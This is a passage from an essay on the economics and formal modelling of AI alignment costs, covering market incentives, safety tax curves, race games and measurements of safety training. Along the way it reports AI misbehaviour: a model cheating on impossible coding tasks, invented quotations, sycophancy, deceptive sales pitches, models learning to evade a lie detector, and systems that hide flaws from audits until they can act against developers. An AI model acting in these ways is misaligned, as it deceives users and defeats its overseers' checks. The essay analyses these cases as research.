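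He also cites work by Chris Cundy and Adam Gleave, who trained a model against a lie detector that reads its internal activity. Lying fell from 25% to 5%, even though they never updated the detector to keep the model from learning to fool it. This evidence is more mixed than he suggests, because Cundy and Gleave also found conditions under which models trained this way learn to evade the detector.

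He thinks the biggest objection is that today's models may behave well only because they are too weak to take over. He replies that they are also too weak to keep a takeover plan out of their written reasoning, which researchers can read, and that nobody has seen them make such a plan. He expects developers to use each aligned model to help align the next, and thinks existing tools will probably be enough.

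Readers of *Alignment will happen by default* disputed how well current models behave. One had asked ChatGPT for quotations from a scanned document it could not read, and it invented some that looked like exactly what he wanted. Another cited Anthropic's report that Claude Opus 4.5 cheated on impossible programming tasks 35% of the time, even when the prompt told it to report such tasks instead. Garriga-Alonso treated the invented quotations mainly as a reliability problem but conceded that they counted slightly against him. Both examples weaken the claim that ordinary training suffices. They weaken the market version of the argument less, because a paying customer would notice and complain.

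A more fundamental objection concerns instrumental convergence, the idea that systems with very different goals would all have reason to seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. A reader suggested that a model might show no sign of seeking power until it could use power well, just as a chess program does not steer towards good endgames until it is strong enough to recognise them. Garriga-Alonso answered that a chess program able to talk would have talked about winning all along. Today's models have been trained on text about instrumental convergence, so he would expect the idea to appear in their reasoning if their goals gave them reason to seek power.

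His answer is somewhat persuasive while models reason in readable text, but much less so if developers switch to methods that people cannot read. It also applies only to the kind of model that people have studied. Garriga-Alonso accepted that nobody has tested systems that keep learning after release, and said that for a more intelligent successor, "we'd like a bit more assurance than that." He later edited a footnote to say that one of his claims was naive and that the rest of the post might be too.

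### The negative-tax argument

The claim that alignment has a negative tax is stronger than the claim that customers will pay for alignment. It holds that aligned systems outperform unaligned ones, so even a developer with no interest in safety would choose them. The 2024 essay that made this case used training on human ratings as its main example. Researchers developed the technique partly for safety, and every leading developer adopted it because it made better products.

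That shows an advantage only over the untrained version, which hardly anybody wants to buy, and the safety part of the training may still cost the developer money. Suppose, with invented figures, that a developer could earn $1 billion a year from a model that only predicts text, $10 billion from one trained to help with anything, and $9.7 billion from one trained to help but also to refuse dangerous requests. The safer model would earn $8.7 billion more than the untrained one. But the developer's real alternative is the model that helps with anything, and compared with that model, the refusals cost $300 million a year.

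Supporters can reply that the best unaligned product might sell badly. Schools, banks and hospitals may not want a model that will help anyone do anything. If their business raised the safer model's revenue to $10.5 billion, the tax really would be negative. But the tax will differ from one restriction to another, so the success of human ratings does not show that the next safety method will also pay for itself.

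One reader of the essay also distinguished the average effect of alignment work on products from the extra difficulty of building the nearest safe transformative system instead of the nearest dangerous one. Alignment work could improve every chatbot on the market and still leave the dangerous system easier to build. The tax would then be negative for today's products but positive for the systems that matter most.

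Supporters of the argument also compare alignment with clean energy. Solar panels cost about $100 per watt in the 1970s and now cost less than $0.30. In many places solar and wind power are cheaper than fossil fuels, so even people who don't care about the climate buy them. Alignment might likewise look like a luxury at first and become the cheaper choice after enough investment.

The cost of solar power fell enormously, but customer demand did not bring it down alone. Governments funded research and subsidised panels for decades while fossil fuels were still cheaper. The analogy therefore supports early public funding for alignment more than it supports leaving the work to the market. Solar power was also easier to evaluate than alignment is. Electricity from a panel does the same job as electricity from coal, and a meter shows how much the customer received, but there is no comparable way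 to measure how an AI system would behave if it could get away with misbehaving.

### Which failures buyers would pay to remove

The market argument works better for some failures than for others.

| Kind of failure | Example | Would buyers pay to remove it? |
|---|---|---|
| Visible and harmful to the user | A coding assistant fakes a passing test | Yes |
| Visible but liked by the user | A chatbot flatters people and agrees with their mistakes | Only if it goes further than they enjoy |
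| Harmful to third parties | A sales assistant misleads shoppers on a seller's behalf | Seldom, unless the law or bad publicity makes it costly for the seller |
| Hidden until late | A system behaves well until it is able to act against its developers | They would want to, but could not tell which product was free of it |

**Flattery.** Researchers have tested the second row more thoroughly than the others. They call this failure sycophancy, which includes flattering users and giving in when they are wrong. In *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), participants rated sycophantic answers about 9% higher in quality and trusted the model more. Fortune (2026) reports that in the version published in *Science*, the number of participants likely to return was 13% higher for the sycophantic chatbot. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful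 and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people talked to a sycophantic, a neutral and a challenging assistant, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say that it understood them best, but were no more likely than the others to say that it gave the most useful advice.

Accuracy can even make a product less appealing. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) gave the same model different instructions and then challenged its answers. The version told to put accuracy before agreement scored 81.9% under this pressure, compared with 59.6% for the version with no special instructions. But about 400 people who used the different versions to discuss policy or improve their emails found the accurate one less respectful and less satisfying. The instructions changed the model's manner as well as its accuracy, so an accurate but tactful model might have done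 better.

There seems to be a limit to how much flattery people want. Naveed and Fain found that versions told to flatter more than usual were rated no higher than the ordinary one. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, Conlon and Schwardmann (2026) had 1,500 people make choices in a range of economic tasks, some with a chatbot's help. The ordinary chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the user's initial leaning than against it. Participants found a more sycophantic version less useful and less enjoyable. Conlon and Schwardmann also compared 54 other models from eight companies and found no clear rise in sycophancy over time.

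Their results also suggest that ordinary sycophancy does less harm than many people fear. On average, the chatbot moved people away from their initial leanings and made them more accurate on tasks with a right answer. Together, the experiments suggest that customers will stop developers from making models much more flattering, but will not push them to make models as frank as they could be.

OpenAI has faced both pressures. In 2025 it withdrew an update to its model GPT-4o that had made the model too flattering. OpenAI said that the small number of users who tested the update had seemed to like it, and that a new training signal based on users' ratings had probably made the problem worse. When the company later removed GPT-4o, protests led it to restore the model for paying subscribers, some of whom said they preferred it (OpenAI, 2026). In January 2026 OpenAI announced that it would retire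 GPT-4o again, and was willing to disappoint the few loyal customers who remained. By then only 0.1% of users chose the model on a given day (The Decoder, *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow*, 2026).

**Harm to third parties.** When an alignment failure harms third parties, the buyer may profit from it. El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small models to win over simulated shoppers, voters and social media users. Harmful behaviour increased in nine of their ten comparisons. After one model learned from the simulated shoppers' reactions, real people preferred its product descriptions to the original model's in 56% of cases. The share of its sales pitches that misrepresented the product rose from 2.28% to 2.60%.

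That is a small increase, and in one case the training made the same model spread less disinformation on social media. The results still show why a seller might not pay to remove this kind of failure, since misleading shoppers brings in extra sales. Ordinary regulation can give sellers a reason to pay, and American law already forbids deceptive sales practices, but somebody has to detect the deception and prove it.

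**Hidden failure.** In the last row, buyers cannot recognise the better product. Suppose customers would pay $20 a month extra for a system without a certain hidden flaw, and removing the flaw costs the developer $5 a month per customer. A developer that removes it gains $15 a month per customer if customers can tell the difference, but loses $5 if they can't, because both products then sell at the same price. The economist George Akerlof described this problem in 1970 in the market for second-hand cars, where sellers of good cars struggle to get a fair price because buyers cannot tell good cars from bad ones.

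Rinehart would respond by making the flaw visible. He values automated auditing because it turns alignment into something like an engineering target, and customers can also compare audit scores. Auditing would move many failures from the bottom row of the table to the top, but it would not help with a system that detects an audit and behaves well until it ends.

### A proof that competition can help users

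Collina, Goel and colleagues (2025) made a mathematical version of the market argument in *Emergent Alignment via Competition*. They proved that competition can give a user the benefits of an aligned model even if no company wants to provide one.

Their example is a doctor who uses AI models to choose treatments. Each model comes from a drug company and favours that company's products. Let *u* be the value of an outcome to the doctor. With two companies, let *b* be what the first gains, and the second loses, when the doctor prescribes the first one's drug. The companies' own values are then

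*U*₁ = *u* + *b* and *U*₂ = *u* − *b*.

The biases cancel, so the average of *U*₁ and *U*₂ is exactly *u*. In general, the proof requires some weighted average of the companies' values to be within an error *ε* of the user's, apart from a constant.

In the simplest version, the user's values are an average of the companies' values, and she evaluates every model and picks the one that serves her best. Suppose the market has settled, so that no company can gain by changing its model alone, but the user is still worse off than she would be with a perfectly aligned model. Any company could then win her custom by offering that model. No company would gain from this switch, so it could not raise the average of their values. But it would make the user better off, which means it would raise that average. This is a contradiction, so the user must already be doing as well as she would with an aligned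 model. If the average matches her values only to within *ε*, she loses at most 2*ε*.

The averaging condition is plausible. In tests on ethical judgements, film ratings and opinion polls, Collina and colleagues found that a weighted mix of models came closer to people's views, or to a stand-in for them, than any single model. But if every company's model has the same fault, perhaps because they all train on similar ratings, averaging won't remove it.

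The proof also assumes that the user knows how each model will behave once she has chosen it, which rules out hidden failure, and that any company could offer the perfectly aligned model at no extra cost. The alignment tax is therefore zero by assumption. The proof shows that competition can overcome bad motives, but not that it would lead companies to pay for an expensive alignment method.

*Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (2026) extends the result to many users who want different things. If companies can tailor their models to each user, and a similar averaging condition holds across the market, every user gets the benefits of an aligned model. The guarantee still covers only users, not other people affected by their choices.

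### When the harm falls outside the sale

A catastrophe would fall mostly on people who neither bought nor sold the product that caused it. Suppose a product with 10 million customers carries a 1-in-10,000 chance of a disaster that would cost the world $100 trillion. The expected harm is $10 billion. If it falls evenly on 8 billion people, the customers' share is only $12.5 million, and purely selfish customers would pay no more than that to remove the risk. A $1 billion fix would prevent $10 billion in expected harm, but these customers would not fund it.

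One reply is that AI products have far more customers than this. With a billion customers, their share of the expected harm would be $1.25 billion, enough to justify the fix. Each would pay $1 and avoid $1.25 of expected harm, provided everyone paid. But customers choose separately, and someone who switches to the safer product alone pays the extra dollar and removes almost none of the risk, because everyone else is still using the dangerous one.

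Another reply is that misaligned AI would also harm the people who run AI companies. This gives them a serious incentive that does not depend on customers. The incentive weakens if they doubt the danger, or if they expect a rival to build the same system anyway, since holding back would then lose them the market without making them much safer.

Liability law could make companies pay for harm to outsiders, as it does in other industries. But a company cannot pay out more than it has. If a company worth $1 trillion caused $100 trillion of damage, it could cover at most 1%, and only if the courts were still working. *Senses of Alignment By Default* accepts the general point, and argues that the market version of alignment by default is less plausible as harms become more catastrophic, more diffuse or slower to appear.

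### Whether the argument needs alignment to be easy

Buyers demand the kinds of alignment they can observe and care about, such as AI systems that follow instructions, admit failure and leave their files intact. These behaviors make up much of what people notice about AI systems today, but they address little of what worries people who expect hidden failures.

Within that part, the market version of the argument can hold even if alignment is hard. It needs only a method that costs less to run than buyers will pay, and a developer that expects to earn back the cost of finding it. For example, companies have spent many billions of dollars over more than a decade on making self-driving cars safe enough to sell. The problem was very hard, but they kept paying because nobody wants to ride in a car that crashes. Garriga-Alonso's version does need alignment to be easy, since he expects existing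 methods to work with little modification.

Even if a solution were easy, developers might not use it. Engineers had developed catalytic converters, which clean a car's exhaust, by the 1950s, but American carmakers began fitting them widely only in 1975, after federal law had limited emissions. Few drivers would have paid extra to clean exhaust that mostly other people would breathe.

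## Formal models of how safety costs change with capability

The alignment tax may be tiny for a chatbot and enormous for a system that can do AI research by itself, though most arguments treat it as a single number. Several researchers have built mathematical models of how the tax might change as AI becomes more capable, and of how large a tax competing developers would accept. Nearly all the numbers in these models are assumptions, but the models are still useful for identifying which facts would make the tax large.

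### Safety tax functions

*Safety tax functions* (Owen Cotton-Barratt, 2024) uses one kind of curve to describe both the hope of solving alignment, after which spending would end, and the idea of a tax that developers keep paying. A dangerous technology at capability level *C* needs some level of safety, *S*, to avert disaster. Cotton-Barratt measures both by the work put into them so far, in dollars or researcher-months, so the required safety tax is the ratio *S*/*C*. The safety tax function shows how this ratio changes as capability rises.

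He calls a problem "once-and-done" if *S* levels off after somebody finds a solution. For example, engineers dealt with noisy signals by inventing error-correcting codes, which add extra data to a message so that the receiver can repair it. A problem is "ongoing" if *S* keeps climbing. Computer security is ongoing because new technology gives attackers new ways to break in. Most problems are a mixture. Error-correcting codes still make every message slightly longer, and programmers can often fix a particular security hole for good.

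The table compares two invented problems.

| Capability spending so far | Safety spending required, once-and-done problem | Tax | Safety spending required, ongoing problem | Tax |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $1 billion | $10 million | 1% | $10 million | 1% |
| $10 billion | $5 billion | 50% | $500 million | 5% |
| $100 billion | $6 billion | 6% | $10 billion | 10% |
| $1 trillion | $6 billion | 0.6% | $100 billion | 10% |

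The tax on the once-and-done problem is far lower in the end, but it peaks at 50%, while the tax on the ongoing problem never exceeds 10%. If developers could not coordinate to accept a tax above 20%, they would cope with the ongoing problem but fail at the once-and-done problem, even though it has a permanent solution.

Cotton-Barratt guesses that the peak height of the safety tax matters most. Coordination should be relatively easy if the tax never exceeds 0.1%, but would have to be very serious if safety ever needed a thousand times as much investment as capability. He ranks the suddenness of the peak second, since almost all new work might have to go into safety for a while after a large jump in capability. The duration of the peak also matters, because people may accept a large cost more readily if it is a one-off. He ranks the long-run level of the tax last, although competition has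 the most time to erode long-run spending.

He expects safety costs to peak because a weak technology needs little safety work, and once it is mature, nothing is left to discover, so its developers pay only to apply what they know. In between, they also pay for research. But costs might peak several times, or never rise above their long-run level if safety researchers finish early.

The curve also depends on how much risk people will accept. The curves for different levels of risk lie close together when engineers understand a problem well and can reduce the risk just by adding redundancy. They may lie far apart for alignment, because nobody knows how hard the problem is.

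The function's main weakness for judging whether a hard problem needs an expensive solution is that *S* adds discovery cost to running cost. Cotton-Barratt acknowledges this and thinks the two are probably linked closely enough for practical purposes. But a 50% peak could be a research cost that one government pays for everyone, or a running cost that every developer must pay.

### Why the peak might come at moderate superintelligence

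In *AI safety tax dynamics* (2024), Cotton-Barratt places the peak safety tax for AI at mild to moderate superintelligence, when systems are somewhat better than people at research and strategic planning.

He expects a low tax for earlier systems, at least where the risk of extinction is concerned. An AI about as clever as a person would struggle to build its own power base or to run a secret AI laboratory with enough computing power to compete. It might instead try to steer a leading company from the inside, but the company could look for signs of this and would control the hardware.

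He also expects a lower tax for strong superintelligence, because by then researchers (many of them AI systems) would have had a lot of practice aligning dangerous systems and worked out much of the general theory. He thinks it must be possible to design a mind whose thinking is useful and safe by construction, even if the first such minds need heavy supervision.

In a middle stage, AI might automate capabilities research much faster than safety research. Progress in capabilities is easier to score, so AI is easier to train for it. Safety research may also require good judgement about questions that nobody can yet test. Before this stage, automation advances at human speed, so neither field can get very far ahead. After it, AI can probably do both kinds of research well, and the balance between them depends on how people divide the computing power.

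Cotton-Barratt admits that part of this argument is symmetrical, since safety research could instead advance faster, which would lower the required tax. Unlike solar panels, which don't help anyone design safer solar panels, AI can raise or lower the cost of aligning its successors.

One reader doubted that a superintelligence would have the necessary judgement, and gave it only a 30–40% chance of being philosophically competent by default. Cotton-Barratt replied that alignment research requires an AI to reason well about questions with factual answers, not to settle questions in ethics, and that developers could train this reasoning on small problems whose answers they already know.

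He says he is not very confident about any of this, and he drew the curve from judgement, without data. The fall after the peak also depends on alignment methods carrying over from moderate to strong superintelligence, which a new kind of AI could prevent. And if developers get only one critical try, as Yudkowsky argues, a low tax later does not help if they could not meet the tax at its peak.

### Safety costs as a power law

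Canale (2026), in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, proposes a version of the curve that researchers could measure. For each kind of risk, such as flattery or deception, the "alignment burden" *B* is the amount of some resource that a particular method needs to bring a model to a fixed safety target. Canale assumes that it follows a power law:

*B* = *a* × *N*^α

Here *N* is capability, usually measured by model size. The constant *a* sets the method's initial burden, and the exponent α sets how quickly that burden grows. Researchers could measure the burden as the number of failures they find and have to correct, the data or computing power needed to reach the target, or the capability lost in reaching it.

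Suppose that the developer's budget grows in proportion to *N*. The share of the budget that goes on safety is then proportional to

*B*/*N* = *a* × *N*^(α − 1).

If α is below 1, the exponent in this formula is negative, so the share shrinks as models grow. The share stays the same if α is exactly 1 and grows without limit if α is above 1. The table shows what happens when *N* rises a hundredfold.

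| α | Burden grows | Share of the budget becomes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | About 16 times | 0.16 of the original |
| 1 | 100 times | Unchanged |
| 1.15 | About 200 times | Double the original |
| 1.5 | 1,000 times | 10 times the original |

The exponent of 0.6 is what Canale measured for one defence of small text classifiers, while 1.15 comes from an invented example.

The cost of alignment depends on safety's starting share of the budget as well as on the exponent α, so a high exponent alone doesn't make alignment expensive. If safety takes 0.1% of the budget today and α is 1.15, a hundredfold rise in *N* brings the share to only 0.2%. The share would reach 10% after *N* had grown by a factor of about 20 trillion. If α were 1.5, it would reach 10% after *N* had grown by a factor of 10,000.

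The threshold also depends on how fast the training budget grows with model size. If *N* is the number of parameters in a model, and developers increase the training data in proportion to *N*, computing costs grow roughly with the square of *N*. The threshold is then 2, and a burden with an exponent of 1.15 would take a rapidly shrinking share of the training budget as *N* grows.

### Why the fastest-growing risk dominates

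A developer has to correct many kinds of failure, and the burdens add up. In the long run, the burden with the largest exponent outgrows the others, however small it was at first. Canale proves that this exponent, not the average exponent, determines whether the total share eventually shrinks or grows.

However, the risk with the largest exponent may not dominate until *N* is very large. Suppose one risk takes 10% of the budget and has an exponent of 0.6, while another takes 0.1% and has an exponent of 1.15. The total share falls at first because the first risk's share is shrinking. The second risk's share catches up only after *N* has grown about 4,300 times, when each takes about 0.35%. The total keeps falling until *N* has grown about 26,000 times, and then rises. A researcher who studied small models would see safety take a steadily smaller share of the budget and might not suspect that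 the trend would reverse. Canale shows that if the total is a sum of power laws with different exponents, a single power law fitted to small models always underestimates the total for larger ones.

Canale also builds a toy model in which every correction permanently uses up some of an AI model's capacity. In one version, the exponent looks like 1 on average, but it is 1.15 for cheating to obtain rewards. When the AI model doubles in size each round, its free capacity rises from 53% to 61% by the sixth round, which looks like success. It then falls, and by round 22 the AI model doesn't have enough capacity for its corrections. Canale says this result follows from the chosen exponents. The toy model is also unrealistic because corrections don't permanently use up capacity in real models, and one round of training can fix many related failures.

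The total safety cost includes only the cost of risks that developers detect and correct. In the toy model, deception grows fastest but adds nothing to the developer's costs because nobody detects it. The developer's tests show perfect alignment while the share of failures it actually handles falls. Falling safety costs are therefore good news only if the tests are finding the important failures. Further audits only partly solve this problem of hidden failure, because they can miss failures too.

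Cotton-Barratt's peak cannot occur in this framework as long as the methods stay the same. A sum of power laws can take a falling and then a rising share of the budget, as in the example above, but never a rising and then a falling share. The peak comes from research and new methods, which Canale's burden leaves out because it measures the running cost of applying a known method to a known failure. A better method could lower *a* or α, but the framework doesn't predict how difficult that method would be to find or how long researchers would take to find it.

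### When safety and capability interfere

Canale's exponents describe how costs grow but don't explain why. *What Is the Geometry of the Alignment Tax?* (Young, 2026) offers a possible explanation for one kind of cost, the capability a model loses during alignment training.

A language model turns text into long lists of numbers, each of which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Many researchers think models represent concepts as directions in this space. Suppose one direction corresponds to safety and others to capabilities such as arithmetic. Alignment training pushes the model along the safety direction. This does no damage if the safety direction is at right angles to every capability direction, but if it partly overlaps with the one for arithmetic, the model may get worse at arithmetic.

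Young defines the tax rate τ as the squared length of the safety direction's projection onto the capability directions, which gives a number between 0 and 1. If there is a single capability direction, at 60° to the safety direction, τ is 0.25. A developer that refuses to lose any of that capability can still get √(1 − τ), or about 87%, of the greatest possible safety gain.

Part of the rate comes from unavoidable overlap between related tasks, as when a dangerous request and a legitimate one need the same knowledge. The rest is accidental, arising only because the model represents many concepts in too few dimensions. If *m* unrelated capabilities share a space of *d* dimensions, this accidental part averages *m*/*d*. With 400 capabilities and 4,000 dimensions, it is 0.1. Increasing the dimensions tenfold would reduce it to 0.01, but it would stay at 0.1 if the number of capabilities also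 grew tenfold.

Larger models might therefore have a lower alignment tax, unless their capabilities grow in number as fast as their dimensions, but the tax can't fall below its unavoidable part. Young suggests plotting the tax on each task against model size to see which taxes stop falling. The theory assumes that concepts are directions and that alignment training makes only small changes. It also takes the safety direction as given, so the calculated tax would still be low if training pushed a model towards merely looking safe.

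### Concentrating the cost on a few tasks

The models discussed so far apply one safety cost to the whole system. In *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?*, Gooen (2026) argues that developers could reserve very expensive precautions for the few tasks that could lead to catastrophe. For these tasks, they might use slower, more heavily vetted models or run many extra checks. Leike's example of internal alignment research, which can bear a very high safety tax, is similar.

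If a share *f* of computing costs *k* times as much as before, the total cost rises by *f* × (*k* − 1).

| Share of computing treated | Extra cost at 10 times the price | Extra cost at 100 times the price |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.9% | 9.9% |
| 1% | 9% | 99% |
| 10% | 90% | 990% |

In Gooen's example, precautions that make 0.1% of actions 100 times as expensive raise the total cost by roughly 10%. But he also writes of reserving expensive systems for less than 1% of tasks. At 1%, the same precautions would almost double the total cost, which few developers would accept in a competitive market. The argument works at 0.1%, or at 1% if the precautions make actions 10 times as expensive instead of 100.

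The share also has to be measured in computing, not in number of tasks. If critical tasks are long and use ten times as much computing as ordinary ones, 0.1% of tasks accounts for about 1% of computing, and the extra cost is close to 98%.

Gooen lists the development of frontier models among the tasks that seem critical, and this could be a large share of a company's computing. Serving paying customers took at most 27–38% of Anthropic's spending on computing, according to figures from its accounts in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan 2026). Research, model development and internal use probably took most of the rest. The part that needs special care may still be small, because a training run is not a series of decisions by an AI agent. But if even 1% of the computing outside customer services needed such care, and this made it 100 times as expensive, the company's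 total computing bill would rise by at least 60%.

Gooen suggests that developers can keep the share small by getting better at recognising dangerous tasks, or by redesigning their work so that fewer tasks are dangerous. Companies already do the latter with money, giving a few trusted people access to the bank account and requiring everybody else to submit a request.

A reader of *Can the Safety Tax Be Highly Concentrated?* asked how tasks were ranked to identify the top few per cent, and noted that companies already run automated checks on every prompt. Gooen answered that he meant the tasks where mistakes matter most, such as work on a database for a nuclear weapons programme. He said that today's checks, by contrast, mostly block dangerous requests.

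Gooen also raises the more serious objection, that the risk might be spread too widely to isolate. If the tasks given precautions account for 90% of a 10% risk of catastrophe, even perfect precautions leave a 1% risk. Reducing that to 0.1% would require isolating 99% of the original risk. An honest system's mistakes probably cluster around important tasks, but a deceptive system could deliberately cause harm during a task that looked routine. Gooen expects that developers could concentrate the risk with decent effort, though he gives no evidence. His argument also requires an expensive method that works, and nobody yet has one for superintelligence.

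### Spending on safety under competition

Whether developers spend on safety also depends on their rivals. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers who buy computing power and divide it between safety and performance. In the model, better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race, and more safety lowers the chance of a disaster that hurts everyone.

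In the main example, safety and performance each grow with the square root of the computing power devoted to them. The parameter θ sets how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If a developer doubles the computing power for both, the odds of avoiding disaster change by a factor of 2^(0.5 − 0.5θ). The odds improve by 19% if θ is 0.5 but worsen by 16% if θ is 1.5, despite the added computing power for safety.

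The break-even point in this example is 1. Above 1, more expensive computing makes the world safer because developers cut back on performance, which makes safety easier to achieve. Below 1, cheaper computing makes the world safer. As in Canale's framework, the result depends on whether safety work has to grow faster than capability work, and the model doesn't establish whether that is true of AI.

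Jensen and his colleagues also found that a huge subsidy to one developer could make disaster very unlikely, since a developer with no serious rivals is freer to be careful. A small subsidy could do harm by encouraging other developers to take risks to catch up. Jensen's summary, *Compute pricing and the AI safety tax*, concludes that discounts for developers who pass a safety audit would probably work better than simply changing prices. The model treats computing power as the only input and assumes that every developer knows everything about its rivals. Developers also choose their spending only once, so they can't respond to what the others do.

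Gan (2026), in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*, models three companies racing from AI that automates programming to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each company gains from arriving first but bears only part of the danger it creates by rushing. In the model, the race takes 18 months and has a 75% chance of catastrophe. A common rule chosen to serve the companies' joint interests would extend this to 69 months and lower the chance to about 4%. Making every company spend a quarter of its computing power on safety, without slowing down, would lower the chance only from 75% to 54%. The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which six companies signed in September 2026, doesn't slow the race in the model because it provides for safety audits but doesn't limit speed.

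These results favour delay over extra spending, partly because of what Gan assumes. The 75% figure is a judgement borrowed from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. Gan sets the productivity of safety research so that a 12-month pause at the start would reduce the risk to 40%, and assumes that half of normal safety learning needs no dedicated computing power, so waiting is bound to help. If safety research is less productive than this, the same delay achieves less. For that reason, *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026) finds that a regulator can guarantee limits on both risk and delay only if it knows a lower bound on how productive safety research is, which is close to knowing how hard alignment is.

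### When restraint is rational

Developers may accept a delay that requires large sacrifices if they fear the alternative enough. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher at Anthropic, gives an example in his essay series *How do we solve the alignment problem?*, as part of a wider case for capability restraint. In the example, two countries could each rush to build superintelligence. One country estimates that the chance of human extinction is 50% if it builds superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if neither rushes.

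If the rival is going to rush, your country has good reason to rush too, because winning means both a lower risk of extinction and a future it prefers. But if the rival holds back, rushing adds 40 percentage points of extinction risk. Carlsmith argues that this added risk can easily outweigh the benefits of winning.

Invented values make the comparison exact. Suppose extinction is worth 0 to your country, a world it leads is worth 1, a world its rival leads is worth 0.5, and a shared world is worth 0.75. If both countries rush, each has an even chance of winning.

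| | Rival holds back | Rival rushes |
|---|---|---|
| Your country holds back | 0.675 | 0.20 |
| Your country rushes | 0.50 | 0.35 |

Each side does best by doing what its rival does. Game theorists call this a stag hunt, after hunters who can catch a stag together but only a rabbit alone. Mutual restraint can last without punishment once each side trusts the other to hold back, unlike in a prisoner's dilemma, where each side does better by defecting regardless of what the other does.

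*The AI Race Is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, a forum post from August 2026, derives a general threshold for when to hold back. Let *W* be the benefit of winning and *D* the harm from catastrophe, both measured against a world where nobody builds superintelligence. If one side holds back, the other should too as long as the probability of catastrophe is above *W*/(*W* + *D*). This threshold is 10% if catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good, and 1% if it is 99 times as bad. One reader objected that political leaders might value winning very highly because superintelligence could save them from dying of old age, which would raise the threshold.

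*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) reaches a compatible result with a more detailed model, in which two companies continuously adjust their speed as safety research advances. Only racing is stable when the danger is low, both racing and restraint are stable at intermediate levels, and only restraint is stable when the danger is high. Restraint becomes harder to sustain if companies can hide their most advanced systems, because one can build up a lead before its rival notices.

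*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) comes to the opposite conclusion. If a catastrophe would hurt every player equally, the harm cancels out when each player compares its options, so racing stays rational however bad the catastrophe would be. The disagreement is about which options the players compare. The harm cancels out if a player can only choose between leading a race and following in it, but not in Carlsmith's example, where players can make extinction less likely by holding back together.

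Restraint by one side is much less attractive. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) models two countries racing to develop AI. If the leader adopts a limit on risk while the follower keeps racing, the global chance of catastrophe rises from 80% to 97%. If the leader instead makes its researchers use older AI models, the chance rises to 87%. These figures also depend on assumed risks, but they show why a country might refuse to go first.

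The difficulty of alignment changes the payoffs in Carlsmith's example. With the values in the table, holding back together beats rushing alone only if it brings the risk of extinction below about 33%. If alignment is so hard that extra time lowers the risk only from 50% to 45%, mutual restraint is worth 0.41, less than the 0.50 from rushing alone, and the game becomes a prisoner's dilemma. If alignment is easy and rushing carries a risk of only 5%, rushing alone is worth 0.95 and restraint is again unattractive. Countries have the strongest reason to accept an expensive delay if alignment is hard but extra time substantially reduces the risk.

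The players also have to believe that rushing is dangerous. Carlsmith warns that some may be mistaken about the danger, or may have values that make them willing to accept it. A government that wrongly estimated the risk of rushing at 5% would rush even if its rival had agreed to wait.

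## Experiments that measure what alignment costs

Most of the numbers in the formal models are assumptions, but researchers can directly measure some of the downsides of alignment. They usually test a model's capabilities, train it to be safer, and test it again. The drop in its scores is the performance tax.

### The first measurements

OpenAI reported the first well-known alignment tax in 2022. Training InstructGPT on human ratings made it better at following instructions but worse on some standard language tests, such as reading comprehension and translation from French. OpenAI reversed most of these declines by mixing pretraining text back into the later training.

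In the same year, Yuntao Bai and colleagues at Anthropic trained models of several sizes on human ratings. According to Canale's summary, models with fewer than about 10 billion parameters (the numbers adjusted during training) lost capability, while models with 13 billion and 52 billion improved on questions asked without worked examples. This improvement fits the argument that doing what people ask is itself a capability.

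These results made the alignment tax look like a problem of small models and crude training that would fade as models grew and training improved. But it came back when developers started building a new kind of model.

### Safety training for reasoning models

Reasoning models write out long chains of working before they answer, which makes them much better at mathematics and science. *Safety Tax* (Huang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested what happens when a developer adds safety training after the reasoning training. The main model tested was s1.1-32B, which other researchers had made by training an ordinary chat model on worked solutions.

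Huang and colleagues trained the model on 1,000 harmful requests, using one of two sets of examples. The first paired each request with a short, fixed thought and a refusal. The second contained long chains of reasoning that ended in a refusal. The researchers then gave the model 1,000 new harmful questions and three reasoning tests.

| Version of the model | Average reasoning score | Harmful answers |
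|---|---|---|
| Original chat model | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| After reasoning training | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| After reasoning training and short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| After reasoning training and long refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals almost eliminated harmful answers, but they lowered the model's reasoning score by 31 points, leaving it worse at reasoning than the chat model it came from. The long refusals lowered the score by only 7 points, but the model still gave harmful answers to almost a third of the questions. The size of this model's alignment tax therefore depends on how safe the developer wants it to be.

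Nearly all of that downside was lost performance. The safety training itself took about 10 minutes on eight GPUs (the chips that train AI models) with the short refusals and 15 minutes with the long ones.

Two other reasoning models trained on long refusals gave less clear results. One lost only 1 point on a science test, but its harmful answers fell only from 50.7% to 42.1%. The other lost 8 points, and its harmful answers rose slightly, from 29.5% to 30.5%. The refusals came from a larger relative of the first of these two models, and Huang and colleagues suspect that safety examples hurt performance less when they resemble a model's own writing.

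Huang and colleagues say the trade-off seems unavoidable when models are trained in this order, but they trained on refusals alone. They didn't mix in reasoning problems, which would have been the equivalent of OpenAI's repair to InstructGPT. Their experiment therefore shows how much damage simple safety training can do, but not how small a careful developer could keep that damage while getting the same safety. Some of the differences are also small in absolute terms. One of the three tests is a mathematics competition with 30 problems, so the drop from 40% to 30% with long refusals was a difference of three problems.

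Other researchers have since tried many ways to reduce the loss. *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026) lists several, including one that keeps safety training from changing the parameters most important for reasoning. *SAVeR²* (2026) instead selects safety examples of moderate difficulty and rewards the model for answers that a program can check. That paper counts the safety tax as zero, not negative, when a model's reasoning improves during safety training.

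### Repairing the loss

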